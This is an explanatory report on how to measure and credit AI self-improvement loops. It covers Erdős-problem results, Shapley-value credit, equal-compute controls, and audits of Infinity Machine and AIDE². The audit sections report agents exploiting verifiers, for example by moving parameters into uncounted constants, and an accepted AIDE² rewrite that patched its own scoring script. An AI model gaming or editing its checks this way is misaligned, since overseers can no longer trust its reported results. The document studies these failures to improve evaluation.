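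We can't infer from the argument how good the system's typical paper is, since the workshop's reviewers never saw the other 34 write-ups. The workshop also accepted 70 percent of submissions, and if three ordinary papers each had an independent 70 percent chance, at least one would get in 97 percent of the time. Peer review is also an inexact check. The team found that about 57 percent of the test data in the accepted paper overlapped with its training data. Lu and colleagues conclude that the system can't consistently meet even the workshop's standard.

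### From 700 Erdős problems to five new answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website now lists. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent based on its Gemini model, on all 700 that the site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what remained after each stage of checking:

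| Stage | Number left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | The website's list |
| Possibly correct answers | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | Mathematicians, including specialists |
| Apparently new | 5 | Literature searches and outside experts |

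The success rate depends on which counts are compared. The 13 meaningful answers are 6.5 percent of the 200 that people graded but 1.9 percent of the 700 problems. The five new answers, three of which solved only part of a problem, are 0.7 percent of the problems. These rates may be too low, because the team did not have time to check the 488 answers that Aletheia's verifier had rejected.

Much of the human work was judging answers that were already mathematically correct. Fifty technically correct answers addressed readings of the problems that Erdős had not intended, often ones that made the problems trivial. Further literature searches reduced the count of new answers from nine to five. Feng and colleagues considered none of the five substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

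They published the whole sequence because people who claim that AI speeds up science often mention only the successes, leaving out the hours that experts spend on wrong answers and on checking whether a correct one was already known. The figures describe one system in December 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models, but a similar table for a newer system would be just as useful.

Readers can't fill the gap by adding up announcements from different projects. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that later records of AI work on Erdős problems "are not exchangeable trials". Some records rest on formal proofs, others on expert review or the researchers' own disclosures.

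### What a report should disclose

At a minimum, a report of self-improvement should contain four things:

1. **All runs.** The report should give the number of runs, random seeds, problems and outputs, including abandoned ones, and the score of each run.
2. **The selection rule.** Readers need to know who or what chose, by which measure, and whether the same choice would happen automatically if someone ran the system again.
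3. **When the researchers set the rule.** A rule written after seeing the results may simply describe the winner. Hu and Tang give a good example of disclosure. They say that they wrote their analysis script ten minutes after the preregistered study began, when 16 runs had finished, and they label as exploratory a later result that includes random seeds they added after seeing the first ones.
4. **A held-out score with its error.** The report should give this for both the starting version and the final one, since the gain depends on both.

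The size of the held-out set limits what researchers can claim. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 5 points with 64 questions and 1.6 with 600. This error reflects only the chance selection of questions, so researchers also need several complete runs to show how much the loop's results vary.

A held-out set is no longer held out once anyone uses it to pick a run, as happened with the leaderboard that guided Amazon's agents. If researchers compare 16 finished models on the same 600 questions and publish the highest score, they need another set of questions to find out how good the top-scoring model is. For a result like the 512-point cap set, an exact check can replace the held-out score, but readers still need to know the number of attempts and their cost.

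## Methods for dividing credit between a loop and its designers

A held-out score can show that a gain is real, but not who or what produced it. The question of credit has several versions, and each needs its own method.

| Question | Method | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What happens without this input? | Removal test (ablation) | The score with the input and the score without it |
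| What would a cheaper replacement achieve? | Replacement test | The score with something simpler in the input's place |
| How should contributors share a joint gain? | Shapley value | The score for every combination of contributors |
| Who made the decisive choice? | Written record | What people and models proposed, decided and corrected, and when |

### One gain of 25 points

A hypothetical coding agent solves 40 percent of a held-out set of tasks. Engineers raise the score to 50 percent by improving the agent's tools and instructions. A self-improvement loop raises the score to 46 percent if it starts from the original agent, and to 65 percent if it starts from the engineers' version.

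| | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40 | 46 |
| Engineers' version | 50 | 65 |

Removing the loop lowers the score from 65 to 50, which loses 15 of the 25 points gained, or 60 percent. Removing the engineers' changes lowers it to 46, which loses 19 points, or 76 percent. The two shares add up to 136 percent because 9 of the points appear only when both are present, and each removal test counts all 9. Adding the gains that the loop and the engineers' changes each produce alone gives only 16 points, because this method leaves out those 9.

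In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method that avoids this problem. The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. The loop adds 6 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 10.5. The engineers add 10 or 19, an average of 14.5. The loop gets 42 percent of the gain and the engineers get 58 percent. With two contributors, each always gets what it achieves alone plus half of the points that need both.

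Splitting those 9 points equally is a convention. Shapley proved that the formula is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole gain and that contributors who always add the same amount get equal shares. The conditions are reasonable, but no experiment could show that they are the right ones for AI research. The removal test is more useful for some decisions. A company that already has the engineers' version and is deciding whether to pay for the loop should expect 15 more points, not 10.5.

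The scores also contain error. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the loop's share could plausibly be from 31 to 53 percent. These scores alone would not establish that the engineers contributed more than the loop.

### What can change the 42 percent

The calculation assumes that without the loop, its computing budget would have gone unused. If random search on the same budget would raise the original agent to 44 and the engineers' version to 60, the loop adds 2 points over random search to the first and 5 to the second. These gains average 3.5 of the 21 points between 44 and 65, so the loop's share falls from 42 to 17 percent.

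A designer can also make a loop look more productive by giving it a poor starting point. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, a Qwen model rewrote its own instruction for sorting questions. It gained 37 to 39 points when it began with a one-sentence instruction, but at most 4.3 when it began with a competent one.

The result also depends on how we group the contributors, so anyone who wants a larger share for one side can list that side as several indispensable parts. Suppose the engineers' changes were better tools from one person and better tests from another, and neither helps without the other. There are now three contributors and six orders of joining. The loop's share drops to 9 points (36 percent) and each engineer gets 8, although the four scores haven't changed. If we instead keep the engineers together and split the loop into a model that proposes changes and the code that tests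 them, each useless alone, the loop's two parts get 12 points between them (48 percent).

The division so far leaves out the starting model. If the model counts as a contributor, and the agent scores 0 without it, there are 65 points to divide. The model gets 51, the engineers 8 and the loop 6. The balance between engineers and loop barely changes, but the loop's share of the total falls to 9 percent. Crediting the model to the people who built it and wrote its training text would give people the other 91 percent.

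### When neither achieves anything alone

Suppose the score stays at 40 with only the engineers' changes or only the loop, but rises to 65 with both. Removing either one loses the whole 25-point gain, so each removal test assigns 100 percent of the credit to the part removed. The Shapley value is 12.5 points for each, regardless of how long the engineers worked. An equal split like this can't be the basis of Lenat's 60/40 estimate.

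Many human inputs to a loop are indispensable. A loop can't run without a starting model or a verifier, for instance. If a report listed six indispensable human inputs, the loop would always get one-seventh of the credit, a share that depends only on the length of the list. Seven contributors also have 128 possible combinations, each of which would need several runs. Weakening an input is usually more informative than removing it, as in the experiment that trained a coding model with about three tests per task and then with about a hundred.

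Each contributor's Shapley value is also 12.5 points in the opposite case, where either one alone would have reached 65, so removing only one would not lower the score. Reports should therefore give the four scores as well as the shares.

Published experiments often leave out one of the four. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems like AlphaEvolve. In one of their problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find the lowest possible value of a certain number. The best earlier value was 0.3523, and every search method they tried reached 0.3521. After they reformulated the problem by hand to make it easier to optimise and to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

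The researchers correctly concluded that the new formulation improved the result more than search alone, which accounts for only 0.0002 of the total improvement of 0.0041. But they did not report what the new formulation would yield without any search. If it would yield nothing, the Shapley value gives search 52 percent of the credit. If it would yield the whole improvement, search gets 2 percent. A replacement test is clearer here. Simple random sampling did as well as an elaborate search system, so the system's elaborate parts added nothing on this problem.

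### Controls that cost the same

A loop uses a lot of computing, and almost any other use of that computing might have produced some of the same gain. A fair control therefore uses the same amount of computing.

| Control | How it works | What the loop's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | The same model proposes changes without seeing earlier results, and the best one wins | The value of learning from results |
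| Repeated sampling | The system stays as it is and makes more attempts at each task | Whether changing the system beats trying again |
| Human team | People get the same resources and information | Whether the loop does better than people at that cost |
| Shuffled changes | The loop runs as usual but keeps changes at random | The value of selecting by score |
| Frozen proposer | The part that proposes changes never improves | Whether the system got better at improving itself |

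Earlier experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) included two of these controls. One rewarded answers by coin toss, which works like shuffling. The other ran R-Zero with an untrained Challenger, which is a frozen control.

A human team is the hardest control to match, because a team needs working hours and salaries while a loop mostly needs computing. For example, the record that Prime Intellect's agents set doesn't show whether people or agents would do better with equal resources.

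Even between two programs, "the same budget" can mean the same money or the same time. At $20 per problem, the simple methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested finished in 1 to 3 hours, while the elaborate system took about 10. A comparison at equal hours would have favoured the simple methods more.

### Gains that controls removed

Many papers leave out such controls. Hu and Tang cite an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, which found that the papers often lacked basic validity checks.

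Harness improvement is a good example of what controls can reveal. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested a published loop that rewrites an agent's harness, on 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers switched off a component that retrieves harnesses other people had already tuned for the same tasks, so that only the loop's own changes would count. Each method got five attempts per task, and the scores are averages across three models.

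With one attempt per task, the agents solved 67.6 percent of the tasks using the starting harness and 69.7 percent using the loop's best harness. The loop ran five versions of the harness, and 79.0 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one version. Five attempts with the unchanged harness solved 82.0 percent, so most of the 11.4-point gain from 67.6 to 79.0 percent came from repeated attempts.

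The researchers also ran the loop on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent before and after. Five rounds is a short run, and the researchers suggest that these tasks may not depend much on the harness. But the test did not show the gain that a reader would have inferred from the 79.0 percent.

Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about program search. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system that resembles AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Random sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method shows the model some earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran successfully, and asks for new ones. It selects programs by score only at the end, which makes it close to a shuffled control, yet it did at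 least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six problems. Two of the three researchers had worked at Sakana AI, which made ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly.

ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck could have decided some of these comparisons. AlphaEvolve did better than both simple methods on five of the nine problems, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Building on earlier programs also helped in some fields. In ten machine-learning competitions, random sampling matched or beat a specialised system twice, while the method that reused earlier programs did so six times.

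Some gains that seem to come from the search may come from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square gives the best known result, suggests where to put the larger circles and recommends a software package. The system found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that mostly just stated the problem. If the hints made no difference, a difference this large in their favour would still occur about a fifth of the time, so the experiment is suggestive at most. The test needs few resources, though, and anyone who publishes a discovery could repeat it with more runs.

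A loop's early rounds can also serve as a control. In the experiment where Hu and Tang's loop began with a one-sentence instruction, the first of 20 rounds produced 90 to 112 percent of the final gain, so a single rewrite would have done about as well as the whole loop. The figure can exceed 100 percent because some later rounds made the instruction worse.

### Gains that controls confirmed

The harness study also found a clear advantage for the loop on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need. In the control condition, an agent kept a fixed harness and learned from its earlier attempts. In the other condition, it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. The agent had 2,000 actions in each condition.

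| Model | Standard coding agent | Researchers' fixed harness | Same harness, rewritten during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.6 | 21.1 | 38.2 |

Rewriting the harness raised the score by about 80 percent with both models. On a second set of games, with 12 hours for each method, the gains were 13 and 8.5 percent. The extra budget can't explain these results, because the controls had it too. However, the agents adapted the harness to each game separately, so the study doesn't show that their harnesses would help elsewhere.

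The table also shows how much the value of a human input can depend on the model. The fixed harness was a simplified version of VISTA, which other researchers had designed for these games. Compared with a standard coding agent, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 16.5 points and slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.8's. People also built the standard agents, so these figures don't measure everything that people contributed. The loop's value depends on the model too. VISTA's designers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0, so a loop could not improve on those scores.

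### Contribution statements, autonomy levels and interaction cards

Scores can't show who made a decisive choice, so readers need a record of what happened. Many journals already require a statement of who designed the study, who carried it out and who wrote it up. Researchers could add the model to this statement, but dividing the work by role, with entries such as "code: the agent", would miss the moments that mattered most. It could easily leave out the one-sentence hint that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets.

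In 2026 the Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia proposed human-AI interaction cards for mathematics, which accompany a result and document the important exchanges between the mathematicians and the system. A card for the Nikodym result would show the hint and what AlphaEvolve had found before it. Because the mathematicians choose which exchanges are important, the full transcript should be available as well.

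Levels of autonomy are shorter but less informative. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which classifies research systems, both stop at level 4. Other scales go up to 5, and "level 4" means something different on each scale.

| Scale | What level 4 means |
|---|---|
| *The Agentic Researcher* | The researcher brings an idea and a plan, and reviews progress while the agent works for hours or days |
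| *AutoResearch AI* | The AI runs the research and has authority over validating it |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | The system forms its own smaller questions within a broad domain that people chose |
| *ZGCM-1* | The AI plans, acts and revises within goals and limits that people set |

One label for a whole project can also hide large differences between its parts. The *ZGCM-1* team rated its AI at level 4 for running experiments and deploying models, but at level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. *AutoResearch AI* puts Sakana AI's AI Scientist at level 2, because people kept the authority to verify and accept its results.

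These scales describe how little people intervened, not what share of the credit the loop deserves. A random search, for example, can run for a week without human help and find nothing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that the scales don't measure scientific merit.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system with seven modes, from no human input to human approval at every stage. It compares the modes in an ablation, which offers a way to connect records of intervention with results. One mode involves people only up to the design of the experiment, and another only from the analysis of the results onwards. The system's designers argue that expertise is most valuable at a few decision points. Comparing modes can test that claim in a way that assigning the system a level of autonomy can't.

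Even people close to a project can differ about how much guidance an AI system received. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system in viral DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system used in gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares this with the company's other statements. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", and the company's technical report says that the search ran without human intervention but that the authors directed the later analysis. These accounts could all be true if they refer to different stages of the work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen,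 said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude, and he was concerned that Anthropic had used that work to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. A complete, dated log of prompts could show how much guidance the agents received, but it would not establish who found the enzymes first.

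### Why credit has no single measure

Even with every score and a full transcript, people could still disagree about credit, because the word has several meanings. One is causal contribution. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. But someone explaining the fire will normally name the match, because oxygen is always there. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, the same person would blame the leak that let it in. What we call the cause depends partly on what we take for granted. We can't decide what to take for granted by running ablations, so they can't settle whether the starting model is a contributor or part of the background.

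Contributors can rank differently by effort, responsibility and deserved credit. A restart led one of Prime Intellect's agents to pick up the Contra-Muon method, which it had missed until then. The restart made a causal difference, but it took almost no effort and the operator probably didn't foresee the result, so few people would say that the operator deserves credit for it. The method's inventor deserves a good deal of credit but had no responsibility for the run. The agents did most of the work, if training runs count as effort. If the record turned out to be wrong, the company would have to answer for it.

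Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 percent. If a result needs two people's approval before publication and both approve it despite an obvious error, each can be fully responsible. A removal test also gives each party a 100 percent share, which is a fault when dividing points but may be right when assigning blame.

It is also unclear whether a loop can deserve credit. Praise usually assumes that someone could have tried less hard or chosen worse, and many people would deny that this applies to a program in the relevant sense. If a loop can't deserve credit, part of the credit for its result may belong to nobody, because the loop's share doesn't necessarily pass to its designers. A teacher has some claim to credit for a pupil's theorem, but not the same claim as someone who proved it, and designers who could not have found or predicted a loop's result are in much the same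 position.

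## An audit of two research loops: Infinity Machine and AIDE²

Infinity Machine and AIDE², two research systems from 2026, have unusually detailed records, so they are good cases for applying the checklist of places where people enter a loop. Both change an agent's harness but not the weights of the underlying models.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system built and operated by one independent researcher. Its kernel, which the agents can't write to, holds the verifiers, the spending limits and the archive of past solutions. An editable "genome" holds the prompts, tools, skills and written advice that direct the agents. In the discovery loop, the kernel picks an earlier solution to a problem, favouring good ones it has rarely used. An agent then works on it for up to about an hour, following a named strategy such as speeding up the inner loop, and the kernel scores the result.

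A separate self-improvement loop proposes changes to the genome. A gate in the kernel tests each change on two small sets of programming tasks. It accepts the change only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times what it was before.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that puts one loop inside another. An inner agent writes, tests and revises code for a set of tasks within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's own code. The loop keeps a rewrite if it raises the inner agent's average score, and the next rewrite starts from that version.

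| Where people enter | Infinity Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (before) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 searches for solutions, and Claude Opus 5.5 proposes changes to the genome | Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the research agent, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash |
| Problems and seeds (before) | The operator chose fourteen problems and supplied most of the seeds, some of them existing records | Weco chose the tasks and supplied a stripped-down version of its own earlier agent |
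| Verifier (before) | The operator wrote the verifiers, and agents couldn't edit them | Weco supplied private scores, but one accepted version patched a scoring script |
| Environment (before) | Sandboxes, time and spending limits, and notes on what to try | A fixed budget per task, and an agent that Weco's engineers had built to propose the rewrites |
| Repairs (during) | Many, listed in detail | The paper reports none during the main run |
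| Selection (after) | The paper classifies all 104 recorded runs, and the operator rechecked the results | The held-out tests used agents from one run out of three |

### What Infinity Machine's operator did

In the fourteen original campaigns, the operator chose each problem and checked it against the literature, wrote the verifier, the seed and the notes, and started the sessions. Between sessions, the operator added a table of what earlier agents had measured. Ganesan calls this table the main way one session learned from another, so a person supplied much of the system's memory. The operator also fixed kernel bugs and certified the results.

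An AI coding assistant helped with this work, and the paper doesn't separate the assistant's share from the operator's. Some of what the table lists as human input therefore also came from a model outside the loop.

The operator had to repair the verifiers repeatedly. In one campaign, agents tried to build the smallest possible transformer (the standard design for language models) that could add two ten-digit numbers. One agent did it with five parameters, and agents in the next session then reported a model with one. They had moved the other four into the code as constants, which the verifier didn't count. They disclosed this in their final message, and the operator tightened the rule. In a search for planets in telescope data, the operator rewrote the verifier four times, twice because agents had exploited it.

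The operator also replaced the search strategies by hand. The original ones suited ordinary optimisation problems, but an agent told to make a safe improvement to a record solution often returned it unchanged. One problem was to write a particular seven-qubit state as a sum of as few simpler states as possible, and the best known sum had twelve terms. Six agents in the first session failed to shorten it, and two of them didn't search at all. The operator then wrote new strategies for mathematics, and the next session produced a sum with ten terms.

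Ganesan considers the operator's changes decisive for several results. Their role in the ten-term sum is less clear than it looks, because another search also improved in its second session, without new strategies. The goal of that search was a shorter circuit for preparing a state used in quantum error correction. In the first session, all four agents returned the published circuit, which has 44 gates in eight layers. In the second, an agent found a circuit with 44 gates in six layers, using an idea that was not in the operator's notes. A second session with updated notes can evidently be enough to improve a result. The ten-term sum also followed a direction that the notes had listed as untried, so the notes may have mattered more than the strategies.

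In a third campaign, which aimed to train a better small language model, 77 percent of the improvement came before the operator replaced the strategies and 23 percent came after.

### 104 runs and one rejected improvement

Of the 104 recorded agent runs in the original campaigns, 39 beat the score of the solution they started from, 58 matched it, two scored lower and five produced nothing valid. Eight of the 39 improved at least partly because of faulty verifiers, which leaves 31, or 30 percent of the recorded runs. Three more runs were lost before scoring and don't appear in the records.

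These runs improved the published results on four catalogued open problems in quantum information. The fourteen campaigns cost about $171 in model usage. The improvements vary in size. One raised a certified noise threshold from 0.064956 to 0.064966.

The record is good evidence that a strong agent with an exact verifier and an attentive operator can make real discoveries cheaply, but weaker evidence that the discovery loop was needed. In three of the four quantum results, no earlier run had produced an improvement to build on, so a single agent run made the whole advance. One agent, working from the rules alone, produced the five-parameter adding model in eight minutes.

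A later campaign, in chip design, depended more on building on earlier results. Three successive runs cut the modelled energy of a calculation from 578.9 to 274.9, then 188.2, then 128.8 femtojoules. But the operator still carried the best design from one session to the next.

Ganesan reports no ablations or comparisons at equal compute. The missing ablation would give the same number of agents the same seeds and notes but no access to one another's solutions. If they did as well, almost all the credit would belong to the starting model, the verifier and the operator's preparation rather than to the loop.

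The self-improvement loop tested only one change of its own. After 16 runs, the system wrote four pieces of advice for itself, including to avoid repeating searches already covered in earlier notes. The operator first had to fix a bug that had kept those runs out of the system's memory. With the advice, the score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, while the score on the other stayed at 1.000. The gate rejected the change because the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times as much. Every discovery therefore came from the system's starting genome.

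That genome was unmodified, but other parts of the system were modified. The strategies were stored in the kernel, which only the operator could change.

The rejection doesn't show that the advice was bad. The gain of 0.017 is smaller than the gate's allowance for noise, and the set that stayed at 1.000 could not have scored higher. The five test tasks were ordinary programming exercises, such as reading a data file, while the advice came mostly from searches in mathematics. A fair test would compare the two genomes several times on new research problems. Until someone does that, the record contains no evidence that Infinity Machine improves itself.

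### Three runs with no human step after launch

Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which a person writes a goal and starts the run. One agent then chooses a problem and writes a verifier for it, and another tries to find wrong answers that the verifier accepts. After the search, an agent that has never seen the verifier checks the result independently, and a final agent writes the report.

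The operator launched this mode three times, at a total cost of $27.42. All three runs tied an existing record:

| Problem | Record | Result | Goal the operator gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code that can correct two deletions | 223 words | 223 | Any suitable open problem |
| A network of comparisons that sorts 31 inputs | 180 comparisons | 180 | Improve an entry in a named table of sorting networks |
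| A code mixing binary and ternary digits | 186 words | 186 | Improve an entry in a named table of codes |

The automatic checks prevented one false discovery. The agent that chose the deletion problem was working from a record of 215, but the auditing agent found a public code with 223 words. Without the audit, the system could have reported this known code as a new record.

The checks missed a reversed score in the sorting problem, where fewer comparisons are better. The agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The calibration step tested whether the verifier counted comparisons correctly, but not whether a lower count got a higher score. The auditing agent assumed that the scoring ran in the intended direction.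 The reporting agent noticed that two scores disagreed but didn't work out why.

No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the mistake didn't change the outcome. If one had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and reported a different solution. The operator made the same mistake in the chip campaign but cancelled that session before any agent ran.

The claim of "no human step after launch" is accurate but covers only the runs themselves. Before launching the sorting network and mixed code runs, the operator directed five agents to survey tables of records, named the table to search, and switched both runs to the mathematics strategies.

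Three runs can't establish that the operator explains the difference between the earlier discoveries and these three ties. The problems were different, and several of the earlier ones had been chosen because they looked suitable for this kind of search. Many other agents had already worked on the deletion problem, raising its record from 216 to 223 in five weeks. Each autonomous run also had only one search session, though only one of the four quantum results had a saved improvement after its first session.

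Chance is another explanation. Four of the fourteen original campaigns improved the published result on a catalogued open problem. If each of the three autonomous runs had the same 4 in 14 chance, all of them would fail 36 percent of the time. Measuring the operator's effect would require running the same problems with and without an operator, with equal budgets and several sessions each.

### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

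AIDE²'s starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its work into every prompt. In the eight-day main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years of human engineering, scored 0.749.

The final version, called AIDE₈₅ after the step that produced it, switches among five strategies. Every five steps it returns to the best solution and tries a different strategy on it. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a typical run.

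Srikanth and colleagues call the run autonomous but don't say whether anyone restarted or repaired anything, so readers can't check the claim as they can with Infinity Machine's list of interventions. People had chosen the tasks, set the budgets and decided how to grade the results. The tasks covered machine learning, optimisation puzzles and the design of agent harnesses.

The inner agent saw only a public score for each task. The loop decided which version to keep using a private score on other data, which was hidden from the inner agent. This mattered because about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score. But the outer agent saw the private grades of earlier versions, so 0.778 is a selection score.

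One accepted change also affected the grading. A private scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever one failed, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as repairing a fault that the agent could have exploited instead. The repair was probably sensible, but it means that code under the loop's control could change how a task was scored. They don't report how much of the rise to 0.778 came from the patch, which could be measured by rescoring every version with the repaired script.

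The patch can't explain the gains on four outside benchmarks, which weren't used in selection. The scores below are in different units. Higher is better, and ± shows one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | AIDE₈₅ | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
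| Machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ beat the starting agent by more than two standard errors on all four, so the loop improved the agent it was given. AIDE₈₅ decisively beat the human-built agent only in programming contests, where the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down one. Its lead over the human-built agent in weather forecasting is about two standard errors and comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

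All of these tests used agents from one run. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, and the paper gives no outside scores for either run. The tested run accepted the most rewrites, so a typical run may produce a smaller gain.

The harness also matters less with some models. When the much stronger Claude Fable 5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash on machine-learning competitions, AIDE₈₅ scored within one standard error of the starting agent.

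*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese technology article, sums up the result as an agent that took eight days to beat a version engineers had tuned for two years. But that same human-built version proposed all 99 rewrites, so the two years of engineering were an input to the loop as well as the standard it had to beat.

Weco could run two ablations to show how much that input mattered. In the first, a standard coding agent using the same Claude model would propose the rewrites. If it did as well, the human-built harness contributed little to the search. In the second, the loop would start from the human-built agent instead of the stripped-down one. About 60 percent of the rise in the private score only brought the starting agent up to the human-built agent's level, so a loop that started there might gain much less.

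### Whether AIDE² became better at improving

Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, points out that repeated optimisation alone doesn't establish recursive improvement. In the main run, the human-built agent that proposed every rewrite never changed. The inner agent got better at research tasks, but its improvements could help with the next rewrite only by providing better code to start from.

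Srikanth and colleagues tested the stronger claim separately. AIDE₄₇, the best version from the first half of the run, and the human-built agent each proposed rewrites of AIDE₄₇'s code in three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but three runs each are too few to show that AIDE₄₇ is faster. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

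According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco has a four-level scale for claims of self-improvement. At level 1, self-improvement is a better use of resources than human engineering, and at level 2, the improved agent is also a better improver. Weco claims only level 1 for AIDE².

Other systems have produced more positive results on this question. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares AIDE² with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose gains soon tapered off when a fixed agent made all the changes. It also describes HyperAgents, in which the agent that proposes changes can also be changed. When researchers moved the improved proposers to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, the proposers produced a gain of 0.630, compared with none for the original proposer.

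AIDE²'s test compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent but not with the original, stripped-down agent that the loop had started from. A tie could mean that the loop had turned a poor improver into a good one, or that the harness hardly matters in this role because the results depend mostly on the model. Three more runs with the starting agent proposing the rewrites would begin to separate these explanations. If that agent also finished near 0.78, then probably either the seven rewrites had not produced a better improver or the tasks had little room left for any agent to show improvement.

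## What people still do when AI companies use AI to build AI

Infinity Machine and AIDE² are small enough that a reader can check their records step by step. The companies that train the leading models use AI for the same kind of work on a much larger scale, but they publish summaries instead of records. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Two of the fullest releases are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

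### The steps that people still perform

OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its coding agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January. Most of their output was still code, but they also gave much more technical help and monitored more training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. That share is a weak measure of who decides, because OpenAI counted tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that implements it. But OpenAI also says that people set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

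| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Proposes experiments and next steps | Set priorities and choose among ideas |
| Setting evaluations | Judges whether coding sessions succeeded | Choose the problems and scoring rules, partly through hired environment builders |
| Allotting computing power | Runs and monitors experiments | Decide which projects to scale up or pause |
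| Reviewing results | Checks proposed code changes for faults | Review code, correct agents during tasks and decide which results to trust |
| Approving releases | Neither company describes a role for it in the decision | Decide whether to deploy a model |

OpenAI gives an example of the third step. In August 2026 it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the training it tracked fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers found other uses for the machines, and work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

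People also steer agents in the middle of tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the OpenAI agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's judge, which is also Claude, counts a session as a success only if it needed no corrections, so many of OpenAI's successes would be failures by Anthropic's definition.

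### Claude's code and Claude's next steps

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure measures only who wrote the lines, and a person may still have set the goal and reviewed the result. The figure is probably a little low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated.

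Anthropic also says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the article, the comparison is with 2021 to 2025, which would include the first year of rapid growth. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The two figures don't show that people write less code. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of the code and each engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024, the remaining 20 percent would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024.

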